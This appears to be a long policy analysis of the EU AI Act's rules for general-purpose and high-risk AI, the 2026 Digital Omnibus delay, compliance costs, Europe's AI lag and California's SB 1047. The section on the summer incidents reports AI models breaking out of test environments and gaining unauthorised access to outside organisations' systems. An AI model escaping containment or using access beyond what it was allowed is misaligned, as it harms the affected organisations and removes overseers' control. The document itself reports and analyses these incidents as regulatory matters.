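The developer must also notify the Commission when it learns that a model it is developing will fall into the category, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) counted only "a handful" of companies that developed such models.

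All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act requires testing and risk reduction but leaves open how much is enough. A voluntary Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, fills in the details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Under it, they write a framework that states in advance which levels of risk they will accept, test their models against it, and report the results to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still meet the legal duties and show in some other way that it does.

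*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright part overreach. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer, although the Act applies equally to Chinese models on sale in the EU.

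xAI's partial signature is a useful piece of evidence. The company accepted the chapter that deals with catastrophic risks and rejected the other two, so safety testing can't have been the part it found intolerable.

Signing also reduces scrutiny somewhat. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for more detailed information. Christoph expects this to put pressure on Meta.

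### What the Commission can do since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to developers, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information from them. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code. It can then ask the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers can avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

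The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Alphabet, Google's parent, had a turnover of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum is about $12 billion. A company with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum of €15 million, because 3 percent of its turnover is only €3 million.

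Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1 percent for companies that refuse to hand over information or give access to a model, but *Article 101*, on the same European Commission site, applies the 3 percent maximum to those refusals too. The Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

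These powers are strong on paper, but the AI Office has few staff to use them. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission enforces the model rules itself, which is an advantage over the GDPR, where privacy cases depend on 27 national systems of uneven quality.

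The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers only if those fail. Its record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also suggests that enforcement will be gradual. It opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

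### When a developer complies rather than leaves

A developer that cares only about profit will stay in the EU and comply as long as

**profit from the EU market > compliance cost + cost of any delay elsewhere**

Compliance delays matter because a developer that sells one model worldwide may postpone the launch everywhere while it finishes the work the EU requires. If it launches elsewhere first and in Europe later, as Meta did with its assistant, that work doesn't delay its other launches, and the developer loses only some European sales.

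The leading developers haven't published what the Act costs them, so any calculation needs assumptions. Alphabet's operating profit in 2025 was about $130 billion. If a fifth of it comes from the EU and a tenth of that share depends on offering Gemini there, the EU market for Gemini is worth $2.6 billion a year. If compliance takes 200 specialists, five times as many people as work on AI safety in the AI Office, it would cost $100 million a year at $500,000 each.

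On these figures, Alphabet gains $2.5 billion a year by staying in the EU, before counting any delay. Gemini would earn about $870 million a month outside the EU, so leaving would pay off only if delays cost Alphabet almost three months of those earnings every year. Each month of delay costs much less than $870 million, because customers keep paying for the old model while they wait for the new one.

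The break-even delay depends mainly on the EU's share of Gemini's profit. If that share were a tenth instead of a fifth, the break-even delay would fall to less than six weeks. How much Gemini earns in total matters little, because higher earnings raise both the value of the EU market and the cost of delay.

The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a model is released, so delays of that length are unlikely unless a developer leaves its testing very late. But the calculation counts only the earnings lost during a delay. A company that thinks a few months could decide the race to AGI would value that time much more highly, and might leave over a shorter delay.

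A company could also stay in the EU and ignore the rules, which the fine is meant to deter. If Alphabet faced a one-in-four chance of the maximum penalty, its expected loss would be $3 billion, thirty times the assumed yearly cost of compliance.

The companies' public reactions fit the calculation. When enforcement began, OpenAI said it had worked closely with the Commission on implementing the Act, and Google said it was "dedicated to meeting all applicable rules", according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Such statements are easy to make, but neither company announced that it would withdraw a model.

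### The wait for Mythos

The choice between complying and leaving applies to companies that want to sell a model in Europe. In spring 2026, however, the Commission had to deal with Anthropic, which was in no hurry to release its Mythos model widely anywhere. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic was limiting access to selected organisations. The Next Web reports that the EU asked for access for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share the model. Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

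The Commission couldn't compel anyone at that point, so Anthropic could have refused in June without breaking an order. Virkkunen pointed out that complying with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory in August.

Anthropic was restricting Mythos in other places too, so this episode is weak evidence that EU rules keep frontier AI out of Europe. It is better evidence of what Europe loses by having no frontier developer. For several months, European officials responsible for defending networks had to rely on other people's accounts of what the model could do. A paper from the Council of the EU describes frontier capabilities as "mainly developed outside" the EU. Weaker regulation wouldn't have given the Commission earlier access, but a European frontier developer might have.

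### The summer incidents and the first requests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic also said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. Mätzler describes the office's approach before these requests as very cooperative.

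Two days later, Virkkunen described the requests in an interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not ask every developer, because it was already in close contact with some. It also asked more than 30 companies how they follow EU copyright rules. A year after the duty to publish a summary of training data took effect, many developers had published only a sketchy one or none.

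While the AI Office couldn't issue fines, many of the big companies neglected one of the Act's least demanding duties, which suggests that they had not simply complied.

By October, the incidents had become the main subject. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the questions covered whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg dates those requests to October, so they were probably a second round.

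On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission wanted more details of the breaches and to know whether they had affected EU-based organisations. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December. By then the Commission had not opened proceedings or found that either company had broken the law.

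### Models that nobody has released

Any such investigation has to overcome the legal problem that both incidents happened during testing, while the Act covers models on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to two exemptions for models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Article 3(63) excludes these models from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) excludes them from the Act's scope.

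Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, also says an unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

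The comparison doesn't answer Scannell's point, since a law can fail to cover a harm that occurs. The wording of the Act gives the Commission a better argument. Article 55, as printed in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks of developing a model, as well as of releasing and using it. Developers also have to notify the Commission before release, which would make little sense if the law didn't apply to models still in development. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of models.

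Both sets of provisions can apply if a developer that puts a model on the EU market has to answer for how it handled the risks of developing it, while a model that never leaves the lab stays outside the Act. The cases would then depend partly on whether the models involved later went on sale in Europe. Bloomberg's sources describe a related theory that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI may have weakened its own position by notifying the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, as Euractiv reported.

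Because of this gap, critics object more broadly that a European rule can't reduce risks that arise while companies in California or Hangzhou are developing their models. By the time a model goes on sale in Paris, it may already have escaped or been stolen. A company could also keep its most capable model to itself and use it only to speed up its own research. The experts on the Scientific Panel take this possibility seriously enough to have discussed recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

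Defenders can partly reply by citing the European Commission's *General FAQ*, under which a developer's duties can extend to a model it uses only internally if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Using an unreleased model to build the next product might qualify, but no court has ruled on whether it does.

Their practical reply is more convincing. Security and containment measures apply across a whole laboratory, so a company that improves them for the models it sells in Europe will usually protect its unreleased models too. When the AI Office asks whether a model can break out of its test environment, it is asking about work done in the United States, and a company that wants European customers has a reason to answer.

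The objection still applies to developers that don't want European customers, and to incidents the AI Office never learns about. Members of the Scientific Panel warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews. OpenAI and Anthropic are under scrutiny largely because they disclosed what happened, and other developers may disclose less if doing so makes an investigation more likely.

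### The burden on Mistral

Another common objection is that the Act hurts European developers more than the American giants, even though its wording is the same for all. The reasoning resembles the findings on the GDPR. Testing a model costs about the same whether it has a million customers or a billion. If compliance cost Mistral €10 million a year and its turnover were €500 million, the burden would be 2 percent of turnover. The $100 million assumed for Alphabet is 0.025 percent of its turnover, so Mistral's burden would be 80 times as heavy relative to its size.

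Both sums are assumptions, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. The fine works the same way for companies with turnovers below €500 million, for which the €15 million limit is more than 3 percent of turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, which should soften the effect. Mistral, unlike its American rivals, can't leave the EU without giving up its home market.

Many smaller developers fall below the compute threshold, but Mistral probably does not. Its Large 2 model, released in 2024, has 123 billion parameters, so by the usual estimate it would have crossed 10^25 FLOP with about 14 trillion tokens of training data, less than Meta used for Llama 3.1. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined the heads of dozens of other European companies, including Airbus and ASML, in asking the EU to pause the Act for two years.

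But Mistral signed the whole Code of Practice that same summer, while Meta, which has far more money, refused to. Mistral probably would not have volunteered for the most detailed version of the duties if it thought they would cripple it. Defenders add that the Act also binds Mistral's foreign competitors when they sell in Europe. They can also point out that the reported investigations concern two American companies.

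The Act probably puts a heavier relative burden on Mistral, but it can't explain why Mistral is behind. The company was far smaller than its American rivals before any of these duties applied, and the shallow capital markets that Bradford describes limit what it can spend on computing power. The burden would matter more if Mistral came close to the frontier, where a few million euros or a few weeks might decide who comes first. For now, the burden is mainly a reason to scale the testing requirements to the developer's size.

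### Trade threats from Washington

The American government treats EU digital rules as a trade barrier. In December 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept burdening American ones. It named Mistral among several European firms that do business freely in the United States. Mistral, the EU's best-known AI developer, could therefore face both the cost of complying with the EU's rules and American retaliation for them.

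In July 2026, the Commission fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, and Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. More friction may follow, because EU governments are discussing a digital tax that would fall mainly on large American companies.

The threats haven't visibly changed the rules for models so far. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on schedule, weeks after Trump's warning. It made its first requests later that month and is now considering investigating two of the most important American AI companies.

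But such pressure is more likely to affect how the Commission uses its powers than whether it has them. Officials decide when to open a case, how large a fine to impose and whether to accept a company's commitments instead. The Commission could treat OpenAI leniently to avoid tariffs and describe the result as a successful dialogue. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the tariff threat had influenced the decision, since a small AI Office that prefers dialogue might reach the same outcome without it.

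Washington's position is also less consistent than it looks. The Next Web reports that the White House is asserting control over who gets access to frontier models. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that at a summit in September 2026, Virkkunen argued that the United States was reaching the same protections as Europe through its courts and state laws, while American officials argued the opposite. Virkkunen has an obvious interest in making that argument, but the more American law resembles the AI Act, the harder it is to call the Act an unfair barrier.

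### Do developers apply the EU standard worldwide?

These rules seem more likely than most AI rules to produce a Brussels effect, because the model that must be tested for dangerous capabilities and protected against theft is the same one that Americans and Indians use. The Act's labelling rules are easier to confine to Europe.

The large American signatories use company-wide safety frameworks of the kind the Code requires, but Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, all before the Code existed. The Code's drafters borrowed from what the companies were already doing, so much of what looks like the spread of European rules is company policy written into European law. California's SB 53 now also requires published frameworks, which makes the EU's separate influence even harder to isolate.

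The EU added penalties, required developers to report serious incidents to a regulator, and gave that regulator the right to inspect their models. These rules could change developers' behaviour worldwide, but much of the paperwork goes to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders can't easily check whether they do. Christoph suggests that regulators in the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea could also build on the EU's evaluation results through an existing international network. This would spread the results without requiring other countries to copy EU law.

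Meta is the clearest example of a company that does not follow one standard everywhere. It declined to sign the Code, and its Llama 4 licence treats European companies differently from all others, though it does not cite a law as the reason. Meta did not need a single standard because changing a licence takes almost no work.

The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could provide better evidence. If the Commission obtains binding commitments on how the two companies contain models during testing, the companies will have to carry them out in laboratories outside the EU, where any security improvements would also protect people outside the EU. Such a change would be easier to attribute to the EU than the frameworks are, unless the companies had already made it on their own after the incidents.

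## The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules

In July 2026, days before most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply, the EU postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028. Politicians and companies had argued for two years that regulation was making Europe lose the AI race. But the postponed rules mainly concern employers, banks, hospitals and the software firms that supply them, not the companies racing to build AGI.

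### What counts as high-risk

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, regardless of how capable it is. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams, rates borrowers or identifies people remotely from their biometric data, as well as AI safety components in surgical robots and transport networks. The list covers particular uses, not whole industries. In education, for example, a system that grades students is high-risk, but one that plans the school timetable isn't.

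Anyone who sells a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make it accurate and secure. The seller must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, before the system goes on the market. Makers of some systems can do the check themselves, while others need an approved outside body. Organisations that use the systems must also, for example, assign trained staff to oversee them.

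These duties fall on the company that markets the finished application. If a firm in Lyon builds a CV-screening tool on Gemini, the firm has to assess the tool and keep the records, while Google mainly has to give it information about the model. Google would carry the high-risk duties only if it sold a hiring tool itself. The rules don't limit how large a model developers may train or when they may release it. They can still weakly affect the race to AGI, because developers earn less if hospitals and banks buy less AI.

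The rules also apply to foreign sellers. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they make much of the high-risk software that Europeans use, such as the Palantir systems that police use in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Nagrath is right that Chinese firms escape most of the cost because they sell so little in Europe, but they also earn very little there, so it's hard to see this as much of an advantage.

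### How competitiveness arguments changed the law

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness to the Commission in September 2024. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that Europe's approach to regulating technology companies hampers innovation. He also criticised the extra duties for AI models above a compute threshold that some leading models had already passed.

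A year later, in a September 2025 speech, Draghi said the Act's first rules had caused no major complications, but he called for a pause in the next stage, the high-risk rules, until the EU understood their drawbacks better. In July, dozens of chief executives had already asked for a two-year pause. In October, the industry group EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) asked for a delay of at least 12 to 24 months.

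The companies also complained, more practically, that nobody could tell them how to comply. The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. Many governments also missed their deadline for appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules.

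On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis presented it as a way of "closing the innovation gap and cutting red tape", according to Eunews (2025). The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once the standards and guidance were ready, or on a final date at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

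It's hard to know how much of the postponement was due to concerns about competitiveness and how much to the late standards. The recitals of the European Union's amending law cite the standards. The outcome fits that explanation fairly well, since legislators moved the dates but kept nearly all the requirements. The standards also weren't ready in time. The Estonian standards body, EVS, announced the first one, on quality management, in *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026) on 21 August 2026, almost three weeks after companies would originally have had to comply.

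But when the standards ran late, the EU could have published interim guidance and kept the original date. Two years of warnings about the innovation gap probably made a delay the easier choice.

### What the Omnibus delayed, cut, added and left alone

The law firm Cooley sets out the new timetable:

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own (hiring, credit, education, policing) | August 2026 | December 2027 |
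| High-risk AI built into regulated products (medical devices, toys) | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Each country's regulatory sandbox for AI | August 2026 | August 2027 |

The delay will exempt some systems for much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to meet them until its maker significantly changes its design. A CV-screening tool launched in November 2027 could avoid the rules for years. Most software changes often, so the length of the exemption depends largely on which updates regulators treat as significant.

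The cuts to the rules are modest. Machinery makers will follow their own safety law instead of most of the high-risk rules, though the Commission must add AI requirements to that law. For some other products, the Commission can switch off requirements that duplicate a sector's own law, but only if that law protects people at least as well, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A component that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger nobody. Some paperwork relief for small firms now also covers slightly larger companies. The EU also softened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI.

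Legislators refused some of the cuts the Commission wanted. One proposal would have ended registration for systems that are on the high-risk list but that their makers judge not to be high-risk. The Commission estimated that this would save about €100 per company and at most €148,500 a year across the EU. Legislators simplified the form but kept the registration requirement, which lets the public see which companies have exempted themselves.

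They also amended the Act to ban, from December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The ban covers both apps built to produce such material and general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against it.

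The Omnibus increased supervision of frontier developers. The AI Office will now be the only supervisor of most applications made by the developer of the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. The European Commission expected its original version of this change to put at least 230 systems under the office. Developers will find it easier to deal with one regulator than with 27, but harder to seek out a lenient one.

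The EU didn't change the duties for general-purpose models or postpone their enforcement. Existing bans stayed in force, and chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI since August 2026. So although the campaign for a delay was about losing the AI race, the delay helped hospitals and recruiters and did little for the companies in that race.

### What compliance costs

Some press reports put the cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes this range to the Commission but names no document and doesn't explain the calculation, so its reliability is unclear. Mills adds that the figures cover only systems already subject to product-safety rules, and that others will cost more.

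The Commission's staff paper gives lower figures. It puts the maximum cost at about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It also says there are "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs, because most of its rules did not yet apply.

The official figures come from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies conducted for the Commission before the Act was proposed in 2021. The researchers imagined a system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated the staff costs of each duty. Accuracy and robustness came to about €10,700, human oversight to €7,800, documentation to €4,400, information for users to €3,600 and data quality to €2,800. The total was about €29,300, or 17 percent of the development cost. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that only a company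 that does none of this work already would pay the full 17 percent; most developers test their systems for accuracy anyway.

These sums omit the biggest cost, the quality management system that the Act requires sellers of high-risk systems to have. This is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. CEPS estimates that one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left this out because most companies making AI already have such a system. That is plausible for a maker of heart monitors, but much less so for a start-up that screens CVs.

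With these figures, one can compare a small firm that has no such system with a large one that does. Suppose the small firm sells one hiring tool and the large firm sells twenty high-risk systems, each at the Commission's highest cost:

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | €2 million | €2 billion |
| Quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | Already in place |
| Cost per high-risk system | €29,300 | €17,500 |
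| Total in the first year | €222,300–359,300 | €350,000 |
| Share of turnover | 11–18% | 0.02% |

The small firm could pay as much for one product as the large firm pays for twenty. After the first year its cost falls to €71,400, still 3.6 percent of turnover. The example deliberately uses a high cost for the small firm, and a start-up that already documents its work would pay less. The Act also lets the smallest firms use a simpler quality management system. The Commission proposed extending this to all small and medium-sized firms, which it thought would help about 7,000 more companies.

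Industry estimates are higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a German AI Association study that puts the cost at €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification. The certification company BSI (2025) charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system, so €200,000 would pay for 84 days of an assessor's time. The Commission's estimate for verification would pay for only one to three days. I'd guess most firms that need an outside assessor will pay an amount between the two estimates.

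The €31 billion in the magazine's headline matches a 2021 estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, of the Act's cost to European businesses over five years. CEPS, whose data the think tank used, called the figure grossly exaggerated. It said the think tank had probably applied the 17 percent to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk. A tenth of €31 billion over five years is €620 million a year. The Commission's own maximum for the whole EU is about €600 million a year including verification, so the two estimates are close when both cover only high-risk systems.

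The Commission also estimated how much the delay would save. It asked companies that had volunteered to comply early how much their costs would rise if there were no standards to follow. From their answers it calculated an average increase of 34 percent, and so savings of €68 million to €204 million a year. The percentages it reports imply that at most 30 companies answered this question. Companies answered by choosing a range, and the midpoints of those ranges average 34 percent only if the 40 percent of companies that gave no estimate are counted as expecting no increase. Without those companies, the average is about 57 percent and the savings are €113 million to €340 million a year.

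American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, several hundred times even the higher figure.

### Did regulation put Europe behind?

Europe lags far behind the United States in AI. Nagrath cites Stanford University's count of 40 American foundation models and three European ones in 2024, and an Epoch AI estimate that twelve developers, seven American and one European, have probably trained models above the AI Act's compute threshold.

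The Act can't have caused most of this gap. It entered into force in August 2024, and none of its duties applied until February 2025, after Stanford's count ended. The high-risk rules have not yet applied. Draghi's report found that 70 percent of foundation models since 2017 came from the United States, so the gap was opening before the GDPR took effect in 2018 and well before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Google bought DeepMind, then Europe's most promising AI laboratory, in 2014, when Britain was still in the EU. Investors may have held back after 2021 because they expected strict rules, which might have widened a gap that already existed.

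Britain, Canada and Japan are a rough comparison. They have no law like the AI Act, and none of them has a domestically owned frontier developer either. All three are rich countries with good universities, so the lack of such a law clearly isn't enough to produce a frontier developer.

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford attributes the success of American technology companies to deep capital markets, a large unified home market, forgiving bankruptcy law and openness to foreign talent, rather than to the light digital rules that many people credit. If that is right, Europe could repeal its digital laws and still not produce a company like Google.

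Capital is probably the most important of these for AGI, because developers spend billions of dollars training a frontier model before it brings in any revenue. According to Draghi's report, funds in the EU raise 5 percent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. Nearly 30 percent of the European start-ups that reached a valuation of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

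Computing power is concentrated where the money is. Epoch AI found in a 2025 survey that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China had 15 percent, leaving about a tenth for everyone else, including Europe. American cloud companies had been using their own profits to build data centres for more than a decade before ChatGPT, and Europe had no comparable company.

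Energy prices matter less than people often suppose. Draghi found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Suppose a data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year pays 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in Europe and 8 cents in the United States:

100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.12 ≈ $105 million a year

If the building and its chips cost $3.5 billion and last five years, they cost $700 million a year in either place. Electricity adds $70 million a year in America and $175 million in Europe, so the European data centre costs about 14 percent more a year. That handicap is much larger than the GDPR's estimated effect on production costs, but it can't explain a gap of three models to forty. Slow grid connections may do more harm than the price of electricity, because a developer can't pay to avoid a wait of several years.

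The EU's single market is still incomplete. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that the remaining barriers between EU countries are equivalent to a tariff of about 44 percent on goods and 110 percent on services. Economists dispute the method, which counts some of people's preference for domestic products as a barrier, so the true figures may be much lower. A French start-up expanding across the EU has to deal with different languages, tax systems and company laws, while a Californian one can sell to 340 million people in the US from the start.

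Bankruptcy law explains Europe's lag in AI less well than it used to. Americans can often clear their debts within months of a failure, while failed founders in parts of Europe once stayed in debt for many years. But a 2019 EU directive requires countries to let honest entrepreneurs clear their debts within three years. The directive came too late to affect Europe's earlier lag, though the lag has persisted since.

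Talent is harder to measure. Europe trains plenty of good researchers, including the founders of Mistral, who had worked at DeepMind and Meta. Many others leave for higher pay and more computing power. The National Foundation for American Policy found in 2023 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies. So America gains people whom other countries paid to educate, which contributes to its lead but is also partly a result of it.

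Many European executives and economists think Bradford understates how much regulation holds Europe back. Draghi lists nearly the same handicaps as she does but counts digital regulation as another. The economists Yann Coatanlem and Oliver Coste blame European employment rules, which they argue make it very expensive to lay people off when a risky project fails, so large companies put their money into safer ones. Economists who studied the GDPR found fewer investment deals for young European firms that work with data.

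Bradford's argument that Europe would lag without its digital laws doesn't show that the laws do no harm, and these critics can use that gap. A start-up that already has trouble raising money may be unable to afford a €200,000 quality management system. The causes of the lag also overlap, because regulation itself fragments the market when national authorities interpret the same digital law differently.

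Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "regulation". If the word includes employment, bankruptcy and financial law, regulation probably explains a good part of Europe's lag, and Bradford would agree. If it means the AI Act, the Act came too late to be a main cause. There is evidence that the GDPR harmed small firms, but none that it determined who would build the leading models. Postponing the high-risk rules does not provide capital or computing power, so it is unlikely to do much to close the gap.

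### Too little relief, or protection given up for nothing

Banks were pleased with the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). In March, the German AI Association had called the proposed changes "meaningful steps" in a position paper (KIBV, 2026), but legislators later rejected one of the changes it praised, the end of registration.

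Others wanted the changes to go much further. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo says the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Businesses have similar complaints about the EU's wider campaign against red tape. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico survey of 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the campaign too slow and complicated. Martynas Barysas of the employers' group BusinessEurope said that efforts to reduce burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks.

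Consumer groups objected for the opposite reason. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns for tighter financial regulation, called the plan "deregulate to accelerate" and said it would harm consumers, Euronews (2025) reported. Norwood gave the example of someone who can't get a loan because an AI model is biased. Consumer associations and some standards bodies had also warned the Commission that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Companies that prepared early have already spent money that slower competitors could put off spending, and those early companies may wait longer to prepare next time.

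Both complaints are largely right. Companies that sell high-risk systems will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026, so Raposo has good reason to say that the EU only gained time. Job applicants and borrowers lose at least 16 months of protection, and the competitive gain is too small to appear in any measure of the AI race. The loss of protection is limited, though, because the GDPR and discrimination law still apply to automated decisions, and many of the authorities that would have enforced the new rules didn't exist yet.

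## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Washington's attempts to override them

If binding rules drive AI companies away, the effect should be visible in California. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters there, and any of them could move to Texas without leaving the country. California's legislature has passed two bills aimed at frontier developers. The governor vetoed the first, which was strict, and signed the second, which was milder. New York and Illinois then copied the milder one, while Republicans in Washington tried to override state AI laws, usually citing competition with China.

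### SB 1047 and the exodus that opponents predicted

In August 2024, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, by the San Francisco senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, if the computing power cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft by even the most sophisticated hackers, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

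If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximum fine would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

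Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk". But Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

Wiener replied that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. He was mostly right. The text has no exemption for developers based elsewhere, so a company that moved to Austin would have kept all its duties unless it also stopped serving customers in California, which has an economy of about $4 trillion. The bill might have discouraged developers from training large models at all, but it gave them little reason to move.

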